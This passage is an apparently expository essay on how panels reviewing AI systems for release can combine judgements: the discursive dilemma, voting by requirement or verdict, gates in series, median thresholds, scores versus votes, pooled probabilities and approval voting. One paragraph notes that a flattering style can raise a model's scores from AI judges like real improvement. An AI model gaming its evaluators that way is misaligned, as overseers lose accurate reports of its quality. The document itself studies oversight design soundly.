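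The votes of reviewers X, Y and Z show why this is impossible. Two of them accept that the safeguards are adequate, two accept that the containment is adequate, and two accept that the candidate is unacceptable. By anonymity and systematicity, the panel must accept all three statements or none. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it accepts none, then by completeness it must accept that the candidate is acceptable, which implies that both requirements are met, even though the panel has accepted neither requirement. The same argument extends to any larger odd panel if we add pairs of reviewers in which one approves everything and the other rejects everything. On an even panel, a tie over the verdict is enough to cause the problem.

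Every way out therefore gives up something:

| Way out | What the panel gives up |
|---|---|
| Rely on reviewers' opinions lining up | Universal domain |
| Adopt one person's judgements, such as the chair's | Anonymity |
| Vote on the requirements and derive the verdict | Systematicity |
| Accept only statements with very broad support | Completeness |
| Accept contradictory statements | Consistency |
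| Ignore what the accepted statements imply | Deductive closure |

List and Pettit consider the last two unattractive, since a group can hardly act on contradictory judgements. Voting only on the verdict also avoids the contradiction, but it leaves the panel's judgements incomplete because the panel never forms a view on the requirements.

Opinions line up in the required sense if the reviewers can be placed in a row so that, for every statement, all those who accept it are on one side of all those who reject it. With an odd number of reviewers, the majority then agrees with the middle reviewer on every statement, so its judgements are consistent because hers are. Discussion may bring a panel closer to this alignment, but nobody can guarantee it.

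Broad support means more than (k − 1)/k of the reviewers, where k is the number of statements, counting each statement and its denial as one. With two requirements and a verdict, k is 3, so the panel accepts a statement only if more than two-thirds of the reviewers agree with it. Fewer than a third can then disagree with any accepted statement, so at least one reviewer agrees with all of them. Her judgements are consistent, so the panel's are too. But X, Y and Z would have to be unanimous to exceed two-thirds, and they are not unanimous on any statement, so their panel would reach no judgement.

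*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) cites the theorem as a warning to developers who combine many people's judgements about how an AI system should behave. It adds that social choice theory provides tools for preventing such contradictions.

### Which procedure is right more often

If each requirement has a correct answer, the procedures can be compared by how often they find it. Bovens and Rabinowicz extended Condorcet's jury theorem to this question in *Democracy and Argument*. Their example is a university department that grants tenure only to people who are good at both teaching and research. In their model, all voters are equally accurate, and a voter's judgement on one requirement is independent of her judgement on the other and of everyone else's judgements.

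Suppose three reviewers are each right about each requirement with probability 0.7. A majority of them is then right about a given requirement with probability 0.784, so a candidate that meets both requirements passes both votes with probability 0.784², or 61%. In a vote on the overall verdict, a reviewer approves this candidate only if she is right about both requirements, which has probability 0.49. At least two of the three approve it 49% of the time. The other rows of the table are calculated in the same way.

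| The candidate in fact meets | Passes when the panel votes by requirement | Passes when it votes on the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Both requirements | 61% | 49% |
| Exactly one | 17% | 11% |
| Neither | 4.7% | 2.3% |

For any panel that uses simple majorities, voting on each requirement wrongly rejects fewer acceptable candidates than voting on the overall verdict, but wrongly approves more unacceptable ones. As *A general method for deciding about logically constrained issues* (2010) points out, any candidate that passes a vote on the verdict also passes a vote on each requirement, because everyone who approves the candidate accepts both requirements.

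The better choice depends on how many candidates are acceptable and how bad each kind of error is. If half of all candidates meet each requirement, independently, a quarter meet both. The three reviewers then reach the right verdict 80.7% of the time when they vote on each requirement and 80.9% of the time when they vote on the overall verdict. In that case, they should vote on the overall verdict if a wrong approval is clearly worse than a wrong rejection. But if 90% of candidates meet each requirement, voting on each requirement has the lower expected loss until a wrong approval is about ten times as bad as a wrong rejection.

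In *The doctrinal paradox*, Alabert and Farré (2018) reached a more favourable result for voting by requirement. They gave equal weight to the share of acceptable candidates rejected and the share of unacceptable ones approved, regardless of how many there are of each. By that standard, voting by requirement was best for every panel size and level of accuracy. With unequal weights, either procedure could be best, and so could a compromise they introduced. The compromise passes a candidate if the reviewers who accept both requirements outnumber those who reject the safeguards and also outnumber those who reject the containment. If three members of a seven-person panel accept both, two accept only the safeguards and two accept only the containment, the compromise passes the candidate, while a vote on the verdict rejects it.

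Bovens and Rabinowicz found that voting by requirement is right more often in most of the cases they examined. Voting on the verdict does better when the panel is small, its members are not very accurate and few candidates are acceptable. In those conditions, it benefits from reviewers who correctly reject a candidate but are wrong about which requirement it fails.

Adding reviewers can make a vote on the verdict worse. With an accuracy of 0.7, each reviewer approves an acceptable candidate slightly less than half the time. A panel of 101 such reviewers would pass it by requirement almost every time but would pass it on the verdict only 42% of the time. The turning point is an accuracy of √0.5, or about 0.707. In *The probability of inconsistencies in complex collective decisions*, List calculated how often the dilemma arises. Alabert and Farré explain that his results imply that, if a candidate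 meets both requirements, the chance that the two procedures disagree approaches 1 as the panel grows when accuracy is below that point, and 0 when it is above.

A panel can also change its quota instead of its procedure. Suppose seven reviewers are each right about each requirement 80% of the time. If they vote on each requirement separately by simple majority, they pass 93.4% of acceptable candidates and 3.2% of those that meet only one requirement. If they vote only on the overall verdict, they have to lower the quota to three out of seven to pass about as many acceptable candidates (93.7%). They then pass 8.7% of the candidates that meet only one requirement. Separate votes do better here because a reviewer who doubts only the containment can still vote that the safeguards are adequate. In a single vote she rejects the candidate, and her favorable view of the safeguards isn't counted.

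### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

Suppose the three reviewers with an accuracy of 0.7 vote on each requirement separately, and the candidate has good containment but weak safeguards. They correctly reject it in 83% of cases. This includes 61% in which they judge both requirements correctly, 17% in which they recognise the weak safeguards but wrongly fault the containment, and 4.7% in which they accept the weak safeguards and reject the good containment. In the last case, the developer might spend months improving the containment and then resubmit the candidate with the same weak safeguards, which the panel has already accepted.

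Bovens and Rabinowicz proved that voting on each requirement is always more likely to give the right verdict for the right reasons than voting on the overall verdict. For these three reviewers, the probability is 61%, regardless of which requirements the candidate meets. If they vote on the overall verdict instead, the comparable figure is 49%, the probability that a majority of them are each right about both requirements.

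Hartmann and Sprenger (2012), in *Judgment aggregation and the problem of tracking the truth*, thought this kind of comparison was unfair because Bovens and Rabinowicz count the result as wrong whenever no complete set of judgements has the support of more than half the members. Hartmann and Sprenger instead compared voting by requirement with a large class of procedures that always reach a result, including one that adopts the complete set of judgements shared by the most members. When voters were independent and equally accurate, voting by requirement was still the most likely to get every judgement right.

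Being right about the reasons does not always matter. Hartmann and Sprenger imagine a city council that rejects a new harbour because it expects the harbour to lose money. The harbour would have been profitable, but it would have badly damaged a marine reserve, so the council was right to reject it. They argue that reasons matter when someone can contest the decision or when the decision-makers' reputation depends on it. Both conditions apply to a safety panel whose findings a developer will dispute, publish or use to decide what to fix.

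### Who draws up the list

Voting by requirement also gives reviewers a new way to manipulate the result. In the table of three reviewers, Y wants the candidate to fail because of its containment, but she can see that X and Z will outvote her on that requirement. If she also votes against the safeguards, which she considers adequate, they lose their majority and the candidate fails. Bovens and Rabinowicz point out that a vote on the verdict does not give her this opportunity. A panel can discourage such manipulation by asking for evidence with every vote against a requirement.

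Bovens and Rabinowicz show that the result can also depend on how finely the list divides the requirements. Suppose containment is adequate if either the monitoring or the network isolation is good enough on its own. One reviewer trusts only the monitoring, another trusts only the isolation, and the third trusts neither. Two of the three find the containment adequate, so it passes as a single requirement. If the panel votes on the monitoring and the isolation separately, both fail, and so does the containment. Whoever writes the ballot can therefore influence the verdict, which is a good reason to settle the list before the panel sees the candidate.

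### Specialist gates in series

A developer can send a candidate through separate panels of specialists, one for each requirement, and release it only if every panel approves. This is voting by requirement with different voters for each one, and it makes good use of expertise. If one specialist judges the safeguards, another judges the containment, and each is right 90% of the time, they pass 81% of acceptable candidates and 9% of those that meet only one requirement. The three generalists with an accuracy of 0.7 passed 61% and 17%.

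Every additional gate is another chance to stop an acceptable candidate. If the gates make independent errors, the probability of passing them all is the product of the probabilities of passing each one. A panel of seven with a quota of five, whose members are right 80% of the time, passes 85.2% of the candidates that meet its requirement. Two such gates in a row pass 72.6% of the candidates that meet both requirements, and five pass 45% of those that meet all five. The people running each gate may therefore think it works reasonably well, even though the series stops more than half of the acceptable candidates.

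Errors at different gates may not be independent. The series would stop 14.8% of acceptable candidates if all five gates stopped the same ones, perhaps because they relied on the same misleading report, and 74% if no two gates stopped the same one. A developer can find out where its own rate falls in this range only if every candidate goes through every gate, including candidates that have already failed one. This takes more work than stopping at the first failure, but it gives the developer the full list of problems at once.

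Requiring a candidate to pass every gate resembles requiring unanimity within one panel, but it protects less against unacceptable candidates. Suppose five reviewers are each right 80% of the time. If all five judge the whole candidate and must all approve, they pass 33% of acceptable candidates and 0.03% of unacceptable ones. If each judges a separate requirement instead, they still pass 33% of acceptable candidates, but they pass 8.2% of those that fail exactly one requirement, because only one reviewer is looking for that flaw and the other four can stop the candidate only by mistake. A developer with several gates may therefore do better to put more reviewers at each gate and use a simple majority there. With seven reviewers per gate and four approvals needed at each, five gates pass 84% of acceptable candidates and 2.9% of those that fail exactly one requirement.

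### Setting minimum levels in advance

These calculations assume that the reviewers agree on what "adequate" means. They can settle this before the candidate exists by choosing a measure for each requirement and the lowest result they will accept. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) proposes such a process for everyone affected by an AI system, including the general public. The participants would agree on measures and binding thresholds at the start of development, separately for each use of the system. A later vote may still be necessary, because it can be unclear whether a finished system has reached a threshold.

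Bachmann and colleagues suggest choosing a threshold with procedures based on the median, which limit the influence of outliers and strategic voting. Suppose five reviewers say that the safeguards must block at least 90%, 92%, 95%, 97% and 99% of attempted misuse. The median is 95%. If the reviewer who wants 97% demands 100% instead, the median stays at 95%, whereas the average rises from 94.6% to 95.2%. A reviewer who wants a stricter level than the median cannot raise it by exaggerating, because the median depends on how many demands lie above and below it, not on how far away they are. Naming a level below the median could only lower it, so she has no reason to misstate her own minimum if she wants the result to be as close to it as possible.

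The median also matches simple majority voting. A system that blocks 95% of attempts satisfies three of the five reviewers, and a system that blocks less satisfies at most two. A panel that would have required four votes can choose the fourth-lowest demand, 97%, which is just as resistant to exaggeration by a reviewer who wants a higher level. Under unanimity, the level would be the highest demand, so a single reviewer with extreme views would set it.

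Taking the median for each requirement separately brings back the discursive dilemma. Suppose the first of three reviewers sets minimums of 99% for the safeguards and 80% for the containment, the second sets 80% and 90%, and the third sets 90% and 99%. The median is 90% for both requirements, so a candidate that scores exactly 90% on both would pass. Yet two of the three reviewers would reject it, the first because of its safeguards and the third because of its containment.

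The panel also has to decide what to measure. Bachmann and colleagues treat this as a multi-winner election, in which voters choose a fixed number of options from a longer list and the method can give different groups fair representation. But the choices of measures and thresholds affect each other. A reviewer might accept safeguards that block 90% of misuse if the panel also tests how quickly the developer detects the rest, and demand 98% if it does not. Bachmann and colleagues know of no work on making both choices together and call this an open problem, especially if the method should also guarantee fairness. A panel can reduce the difficulty by choosing the measures first and asking reviewers for thresholds only after they have seen the complete list, although they may then regret some of the measures they chose.

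## What a vote leaves out compared with a score

A vote doesn't show how far a reviewer's score was from her passing bar, or how sure she was of the score. Either piece of information can change what the panel should do.

### How bad a rejected candidate looked

In the example with five reviewers, A's scores are 9, 9, 8, 1 and 2, which average 5.8. Suppose Reviewers 4 and 5 took a milder view of A's faults and gave it 5 and 4 instead. Both scores are still below the bar of 6, and both reviewers still rank A last, so every vote and ranking stays the same. But A's average rises to 7.0, which is now above B's 6.4.

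A panel that required an average score of at least 6 would stop A in the first case and pass it in the second, while a majority vote passes A both times. A score of 1 from Reviewer 4 might mean that she got working instructions for a cyberattack out of A, while a 5 might mean that she found some of its refusals a little weak. But an average isn't automatically the right way to account for this difference. It treats a score five points below 6 as five times as bad as a score one point below, which makes sense only if reviewers use the points to express something like expected harm.

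A score's distance from the bar can grow or shrink by any factor without changing the vote. *Binarization Flattens the Score Space* (Cole, 2026) applies this to developers who train a model on an AI judge's pass-or-fail verdicts. If training stretches the scores on one criterion away from the bar, the failures get worse and the passes get better, but every verdict stays the same. Cole proved that, if scores follow a normal distribution, adding a third grade with its own fixed cutoff to pass and fail is enough to reveal any such stretch.

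Cole then artificially stretched the scores of one AI judge, which rated answers to mathematics and science problems on seven criteria. The pass-or-fail verdicts revealed none of these stretches. With three grades and 1,024 answers, a statistical test would detect a stretch of 1.5 times in at least 96.5% of attempts, with a false alarm rate of 5%. Detection would be worse on a real panel, because the test used the exact score distributions from before and after the change. The underlying model also failed on a third set of answers, about health. No number of grades reveals every problem. If a flattering style raises a model's scores on all criteria in the same pattern as real improvement, even exact scores look the same in both cases.

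### How sure each reviewer was

Three reviewers start out thinking a candidate is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and each then sees independent evidence. Two now put the probability that it is safe at 55%, and the third puts it at 1%. If each approves any candidate she considers more likely safe than not, this one passes two to one, even though it is almost certainly unsafe given all their evidence.

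To combine the three reports, first convert each probability into odds. A probability of 55% is odds of 55/45, and 1% is odds of 1/99. With an even prior, a reviewer's odds show how much more likely her evidence would be if the candidate were safe than if it were unsafe. Independent evidence multiplies, just as independent votes did in the earlier formula, so

(55/45) × (55/45) × (1/99) ≈ 0.0151.

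Converting the odds back to a probability gives 0.0151/1.0151, or about a 1.5% chance that the candidate is safe. An analyst who had only the two approvals and one rejection, and assumed that each reviewer was right 80% of the time, would get odds of 4 to 1 that it was safe. The votes don't show that the two reviewers who approved were only slightly in favor and the one who rejected was nearly certain. It would take 23 reviewers who were each 55% sure the candidate was safe to outweigh her.

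Votes can also make a panel too cautious. If three reviewers with independent evidence each think a candidate is 85% likely to be safe, and each requires 90% to pass it, all three reject it. Their combined odds that it is safe are (85/15)³, or about 182 to 1, which is a probability of 99.5%.

Each reviewer's odds already include the prior, so multiplying them together counts it once per reviewer. If the prior isn't even, the analyst has to divide the product by the prior odds once for every reviewer after the first. With prior odds of 4 to 1, the reports of 55%, 55% and 1% would give a pooled probability of about 0.1%.

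Multiplying odds puts a lot of weight on the most extreme probability. If the third reviewer had said 10% instead of 1%, the pooled probability would be 14%. If she had said zero, it would be zero regardless of what the others said. If three reviewers all base their 85% on the same report, their combined probability should still be 85%, but multiplying their odds gives 99.5%.

Reported confidence is useful only if it tracks accuracy, and the doctors' confidence in the diagnosis study described earlier tracked it poorly. AI reviewers may do better. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested two AI classifiers that give a probability for each permitted answer. On six of seven sets of graded judgements, the classifiers' confidence helped separate their right answers from their wrong ones. But when one classifier was confidently wrong, ordinary AI judges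 gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, so multiplying their odds would have made the mistake look more certain.

### How much information a vote keeps

Statisticians can calculate the loss exactly under some simplifying assumptions. Let θ be the candidate's true quality. Each reviewer's score is θ plus an independent error from a normal distribution with a known standard deviation σ. All reviewers have the same bar b, which the analyst knows. Write d = (θ − b)/σ for the distance between the candidate's quality and the bar, in standard deviations. Then a reviewer approves with probability Φ(d), the area under the standard bell curve to the left of d, and

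information in a vote ÷ information in a score = φ(d)² / [Φ(d)(1 − Φ(d))],

where φ(d) is the height of the curve at d.

"Information" here means Fisher information, which measures how precisely the data can determine θ. Twice the information allows an estimate with half the variance, at least in large panels. A score has information 1/σ². For a vote, the probability of approval changes with quality at the rate φ(d)/σ, and the variance of the vote is Φ(d)(1 − Φ(d)). The vote's information is the square of that rate divided by that variance, which gives the formula.

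| Quality above the bar, in standard deviations | Reviewers who approve | Information in a vote, compared with a score | Votes needed to match seven scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 64% | 11 |
| 1 | 84% | 44% | 16 |
| 2 | 98% | 13% | 53 |
| 3 | 99.9% | 1.5% | 480 |

The same figures apply below the bar, with rejections in place of approvals. The value at the bar is exactly 2/π. Votes become less informative further from the bar because nearly everyone votes the same way. If a candidate is two standard deviations above the bar, all seven panel members approve it 85% of the time, and a unanimous vote does little to distinguish it from a much better candidate.

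Engineers face this problem with sensors that reduce communication by sending a single bit, such as whether a reading is above a threshold. Kipnis and Duchi (2017), in *Mean Estimation from Adaptive One-bit Measurements*, proved that the answer to a yes-or-no question about a normally distributed reading can keep at most 2/π of the reading's information about the mean. A network of such sensors therefore needs at least π/2 (about 1.57) times as many readings to match the accuracy of one that sends exact values. Kipnis and Duchi reached this limit by having each sensor compare its reading with an estimate based on earlier answers. A panel can similarly recover detail by asking further questions. *Asymptotic Parameter Tracking Performance with Measurement Data of 1-bit Resolution* (2014) gives the same 2/π factor for one-bit receivers of very weak signals.

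A vote loses more information when each reviewer has a private bar for passing. If the reviewers' bars vary as much as their errors do, a vote on a candidate at the average bar has only 32% of a score's information, even when the analyst knows that average. *Performance Analysis for Pilot-based 1-bit Channel Estimation with Unknown Quantization Threshold* (2016) studied a related problem, where a receiver must estimate its own threshold. Not knowing the threshold made no difference when the signal was weak compared with the noise, but it could matter considerably when the signal was of medium strength.

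### When a vote loses little or nothing

In Condorcet's model, each reviewer sees either a good sign or a bad one, and all signs are equally reliable, so her vote conveys everything she knows. Some safety questions are close to this. If the only issue is whether a candidate broke out of its test environment, a scale from 0 to 10 adds no information to a yes-or-no vote. Scores are also redundant once the panel has committed to a quota.

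A panel may still reach the right verdict even when each vote loses most of a score's information about quality. Under the assumptions above, a panel of seven reviewers wrongly rejects a candidate half a standard deviation above the bar 9% of the time if it averages scores and 14% of the time if it takes a majority vote. For a candidate one standard deviation above the bar, the figures are 0.4% and 1.5%. At two standard deviations, each vote has only 13% of a score's information, but the majority vote is wrong in fewer than one case in 100,000.

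Votes lose the most information about candidates that clearly pass or clearly fail. This loss often doesn't matter if a panel only wants to know whether a candidate reaches the bar, but it does if the panel wants to know the safety margin. If successive versions of a model fall from 9 to 8 to 7, a panel may keep approving them unanimously, whereas with scores it could see the decline while there is still time to react.

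Votes may also be the better choice if reviewers' time is limited. According to *On Quantizer Design for Distributed Bayesian Estimation in Sensor Networks* (2014), it is best for every sensor to send one bit when the variance of the noise is more than about twice the variance of the quantity being estimated. Likewise, if a careful score takes three times as long as a vote, a panel can learn more about a candidate near the bar from three people's votes than from one person's score, but only if the additional reviewers judge independently.

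### Why a panel might still prefer votes

Reviewers use scales differently. If one reviewer gives everything between 5 and 7 and another uses the whole range from 0 to 10, the second will usually decide which of two candidates has the higher average, even if her judgement is no better. Votes remove this advantage, provided that each reviewer's bar fits her own way of using the scale. Spreading a reviewer's scores further from her bar doesn't change her votes. Cole treats this as a defect, but it is useful when the spread comes from the reviewer's habits and has nothing to do with the candidate.

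Reviewers who care about the outcome can also exaggerate their scores. With the milder scores from Reviewers 4 and 5, A averages 7.0 and B averages 6.4. Reviewer 4 thinks B is safer, so she could lower her score for A from 5 to 0, which brings A's average down to 6.0 and puts B ahead. Reviewers 1, 2 and 3 could respond by each giving A a 10, which raises its average to 6.8. If everybody uses only 0 and 10, the scores are equivalent to votes, because A's average is twice its number of approvals and a required average of 6 is the same as a majority of three.

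A score can also look more precise than the reviewer's judgment is. In *Autorubric* (2026), an AI judge that graded answers on several ordered scales matched the human grade exactly 44.4% of the time and was within one grade 87.3% of the time. On such a scale, a one-grade difference between two candidates may mean very little.

Finally, a vote makes it clear who supported a release, while a score may not. If a candidate causes harm after release, a reviewer who gave it 5.5 can say she warned against it, and if it doesn't, she can say she had no serious objection.

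### Experiments with votes and grades

A test of AI research assistants seems to favour votes. *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared three AI judges with nine human experts on whether long research reports satisfied, partially satisfied or did not satisfy specific criteria. Agreement between the AI judges and the experts, measured by macro F1 (maximum 1), was 0.53 to 0.57. It rose to between 0.72 and 0.76 when the researchers merged "partially satisfied" into "not satisfied". They concluded that partial credit adds ambiguity without helping to tell good work from bad.

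That conclusion is too strong, because merging two grades removes every disagreement between them, so agreement was likely to rise whichever format was better. Random guessing among equally common grades would score 0.33 with three grades and 0.50 with two. The merger also did not change the ranking of the three research assistants.

Merging the middle grade had a much larger effect in *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), which ranks AI judges by how well they assess other AI systems' use of software tools. The rankings with two grades and with three were essentially unrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.03. But the merger always counted a middle grade as correct, so judges that hedged did artificially well. A safety panel that converts grades into votes must also decide whether "partly adequate" counts as an approval, and its verdict may depend on that choice.

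The evidence on human raters is limited and conflicting. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, reports that Mallinar and colleagues got raters to agree more by breaking broad graded scales into many specific yes-or-no questions. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies in which people judging computer-generated text agreed more on fine scales than on coarse or yes-or-no ones. Both findings could be right, because Mallinar and colleagues changed the questions as well as the answer options. "Does the reply mention the main side effect?" is easier to agree on than "How complete is the reply?", whatever the answer options. Counting the yeses also produces a graded score.

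Li and colleagues asked 12 graduate students and six AI models to rate 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. They measured agreement between the average human score and the average AI score with an index on which 1 means perfect agreement.

| Scale | Agreement between people and AI models |
|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.853 |
| 0–10 | 0.805 |
| 0–100 | 0.840 |

The raters could use fractions on every scale, so the number of available values doesn't explain why 0–10 did worse. People and models apparently place their scores differently when the range changes. The study had no yes-or-no version, so its results can help a panel choose a scoring scale but not decide whether to use scores instead of votes.

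Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, tested ten AI models on both formats, but with different tasks. For the graded task, they compared the models' toxicity or sentiment ratings of about 1,000 sentences with those of 10 to 15 people per sentence. After conversion to a scale of 1 to 7, the average error was 0.44 points on the finer scales (0–1 and 0–100) and 0.55 on the coarser ones (1–7 and −3 to 3). Changing only the scale moved a judge's average rating by up to 0.93 points. Most of this shift came from the scale centred on zero, perhaps because the models associated zero with "neutral".

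In the yes-or-no task, models judged whether each of 600 answers was correct, with the correct answer provided. They were right 96.5% of the time on average. With a short prompt, 81% of their errors were wrong approvals, compared with 52% with a long one. On items where nearly all the judges agreed, some models erred only by approving wrong answers and others only by rejecting correct ones. AI reviewers with almost identical accuracy can therefore differ greatly in how readily they approve an answer. The researchers took the correct verdicts partly from the judges' own consensus, so the accuracy figures are less certain than the differences between models.

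Rao and Callison-Burch also used different material for the two formats. Three AI judges matched the human verdict in 70% to 80% of yes-or-no cases. On a set of graded essays by language learners, they matched the human grade 14% to 30% of the time, while human raters matched one another 51% of the time. On six of the seven graded sets, the AI judges gave lower grades on average than people did. If a panel applied a passing score meant for human raters to grades from such judges, it would reject too many candidates.

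Safety tests sometimes use more grades where severity matters. *PersistBench* (2026), which tests how AI systems use what they remember about a user, grades two kinds of harmful behaviour on a five-point scale and helpful behaviour on a three-point scale. Its designers compared scales of five to ten points on 30 samples and found that three AI judges agreed with each other most on the five-point scale. They didn't test shorter scales, and exact agreement is usually easier with fewer grades.

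None of these experiments had the same AI judges vote on and separately grade the same items, and then checked both results against an independent answer. They show that the format changes the result, but not which format leads to better decisions. A developer could run such an experiment using candidates with planted flaws of varying severity.

### Approval with conditions

An "approve with conditions" option lets a reviewer say what would change her vote, but such votes are hard to count. Suppose one of five reviewers approves a candidate outright, two approve it only if access is limited to vetted users, and two approve it only if the developer monitors every conversation. If nobody objects to extra restrictions, the candidate has one approval as submitted, three with either restriction alone, and five with both. Counting every conditional approval as an approval would unanimously pass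 the candidate as submitted, which four of the five reviewers reject.

The panel can avoid this by treating a conditional approval as a vote to reject the candidate as submitted and approve a specific new one. It then votes on the new candidate, and this vote also shows whether anyone dislikes another reviewer's conditions. Each condition has to be precise enough for someone to check before release. A condition such as "with appropriate monitoring" leaves the decision to whoever interprets "appropriate".

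### Verbal grades and the median

Using a few grades instead of pass or fail recovers much of the information a vote loses. Under the same assumptions as before, three grades with well-placed cutoffs keep up to 81% of a score's information, and five keep up to 92%. *Optimal Scalar Quantization for Parameter Estimation* (2013) shows that, once there are many grades, doubling their number cuts the remaining loss by about three quarters. A third grade is especially useful for candidates far from the bar. For a candidate two standard deviations above it, adding a second cutoff one standard deviation above the bar raises the information kept from 13% to 46% of a score's.

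Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki proposed majority judgment, in which voters grade candidates in words and each candidate receives its median grade. With an even number of voters, the lower of the two middle grades counts as the median. A panel can agree in advance on what each word means, whereas few people could explain the difference between a 6 and a 7.

In the example, let scores of 0 to 2 mean "dangerous", 3 to 5 "doubtful", 6 and 7 "acceptable", and 8 to 10 "clearly safe". A's median grade is "clearly safe", B's is "acceptable" and C's is "doubtful". As with minimum levels, Reviewer 4 can't lower A's median by exaggerating, because her grade is already below it.

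Because the median resists exaggeration, it also fails to reflect severity. A's median is "clearly safe" whether Reviewers 4 and 5 call it "dangerous" or "doubtful". With an odd number of reviewers, requiring a median of at least "acceptable" gives exactly the same verdicts as a majority vote with the bar at "acceptable". The grades are still useful because the panel can see the full list. A chair who sees two grades of "dangerous" knows to ask for the evidence before the decision becomes final, but might not ask after seeing only two rejections.

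### Asking for probabilities and setting the bar afterwards

A panel can also ask each reviewer only for the probability that the candidate is safe, and decide later how much risk to accept. The panel must first define "safe", then pool the reports and apply the earlier rule for weighing losses. As a probability, the bar is W / (W + R), where W and R are again the losses from a wrong approval and a wrong rejection. If a wrong approval is 20 times as bad as a wrong rejection, the bar is 95.2%. The three independent reports of 85%, which combine to odds of 182 to 1, would be enough for release if a wrong approval were at most 182 times as bad.

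This procedure separates disagreements about facts from disagreements about how much risk to accept, which a vote mixes together. The reported probabilities also remain useful if the consequences of a mistake change. For example, if the developer limits a release to a few hundred vetted users, a mistake would do less harm, so the panel can apply a lower bar to the probabilities it already has, unless the restriction also changes how likely the candidate is to be safe. If the reviewers had instead voted on whether the candidate met a 95% bar, they would have to vote again.

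In *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, Gans (2026) studied the same choice in training prediction software. A developer can build the costs of errors into training, or train the software to report accurate probabilities and apply the costs afterwards. Gans proved that the second approach is at least as good for any set of costs, provided that building in the costs reduces the benefit of learning fine distinctions. If the trained software no longer distinguishes two cases, no bar chosen later can separate them.

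But Gans also found that building in the costs can be better when people find probabilities hard to use. Leaders under pressure might treat 93% as a pass even though the bar is 95%, while a plain rejection would be harder to misread.

The procedure depends on reviewers reporting what they believe. A *proper scoring rule* encourages this by penalising wrong forecasts so that honest reports have the lowest expected penalty. For example, a reviewer who reports probability p could lose (1 − p)² points if the candidate turns out to be safe and p² if it doesn't. If she believes 80%, her expected penalty is 0.16 for reporting 80% and about 0.20 for reporting 99%. The panel can apply such a rule only when it eventually learns the truth, and it may never learn whether a rejected candidate was safe. Test candidates with known flaws would help here too.

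A scoring rule may not restrain a reviewer who cares more about the outcome than about her points. When the panel multiplies odds, she can stop almost any candidate by reporting 0.01%. Taking the median instead would protect the panel from her, but it would also discard a real warning, since the median of 55%, 55% and 1% is 55%. A panel can keep multiplying odds, limit reports to between 1% and 99%, and require evidence from anyone who reports a number near either limit.

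## Choosing among several candidates with approvals or rankings

Several candidates may pass when the developer can release only one. The usual rule, which voting theorists call *approval voting*, then picks the candidate with the most approvals. In the example with five reviewers, A and B both pass if the quota is three, and approval voting selects B by five approvals to three. Whether B is the right choice depends on what the reviewers think of the candidates beyond whether each is acceptable.

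### When reviewers see only two classes

Approval voting loses nothing if each reviewer sorts the candidates into an acceptable and an unacceptable group and doesn't care which member of a group the developer releases. Voting theorists call such preferences *dichotomous*. A reviewer then prefers candidate x to candidate y only if she approves x and rejects y. Anyone who approves both adds one approval to each, so

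approvals of x − approvals of y = reviewers who prefer x − reviewers who prefer y.

The candidate with the most approvals therefore never loses a majority comparison with another candidate. A candidate that wins every such comparison is a *Condorcet winner*. Brams and Fishburn (1978) proved in *Approval Voting* that approval voting selects the Condorcet winner whenever all voters have dichotomous preferences. No other system with a single ballot and no rankings always does so.

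Dichotomous preferences also prevent cycles. If three reviewers rank the candidates A, B, C, then B, C, A, and then C, A, B, two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. With dichotomous preferences, the majority comparisons follow the numbers of approvals, and numbers can't form a circle. Maniquet and Mongin (2015), in *Approval voting and Arrow's impossibility theorem*, credit this observation to Inada in 1964 and extend May's theorem on majority rule to three or more candidates. They prove that counting approvals is the only way to order the candidates that meets four conditions:

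- It does not matter which reviewer holds which preferences.
- The order of two candidates depends only on how each reviewer compares those two.
- If every reviewer is indifferent between two candidates, so is the panel.
- If every reviewer prefers one candidate to another, so does the panel.

Maniquet and Mongin also prove that no rule meets these conditions if the panel's own result can have only two classes. Quota rules can still produce pass-or-fail decisions because they break the second condition. Suppose two reviewers must both approve a candidate, and the first approves x and rejects y. If the second rejects both, both fail, but if the second approves both, only x passes. The second reviewer is indifferent between x and y in either case, so neither reviewer's comparison of them changes, but the panel's does. A quota rule depends on whether each reviewer finds a candidate acceptable,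 which can't be determined from comparisons between candidates alone.

Honest voting is also safe when a reviewer's preferences are dichotomous, meaning she sees candidates only as acceptable or unacceptable. Whatever the others do, she can't do better than approve every acceptable candidate and no others. If she instead ranks three candidates without ties, Brams and Fishburn show that two ballots remain reasonable, one approving only her favourite and the other approving her top two. Which is better depends on how the others vote.

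Reviewer 1 scores A at 9 and B at 7, so she approves both at a bar of 6. But she prefers A, and her approval of B helps B beat A. If Reviewers 1, 2 and 3 all withheld approval from B, A would win three to two. B would also miss the quota, although all five reviewers consider it acceptable. Using the same votes to pass candidates and to choose among them therefore gives reviewers a reason to fail acceptable ones.

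Strictly dichotomous preferences are probably rare. *Dichotomous Preferences* (Barbaro and Kurella, 2025) tested looser definitions on data from surveys and experiments in political elections. One definition requires a voter's ratings to vary less within the approved and disapproved groups than between them, and about 50% to 70% of respondents met it. Depending on the data set, 10% to 30% rated a candidate they disapproved of at least as highly as one they approved, though many of these were ties.

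Safety reviewers may differ from voters, but the same problem can arise with them. Reviewer 4's scores of 1, 6 and 7 fall into two natural groups, with the bar between them. Reviewer 5's scores of 2, 5 and 6 also fall into two natural groups, but with the bar at 6, C fails with a 5 just as A fails with a 2.

### Moving the bar

Reviewers 1, 2 and 3 score A higher than B, so three of the five reviewers prefer A. Their approvals don't show this because these three approve both candidates. In the table, the scores stay fixed and only the common bar changes.

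| Bar | Approvals of A | Approvals of B | Approvals of C | Most approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 | B and C |
| 5 | 3 | 5 | 3 | B |
| 6 | 3 | 5 | 1 | B |
| 7 | 3 | 2 | 1 | A |
| 9 | 2 | 0 | 0 | A |

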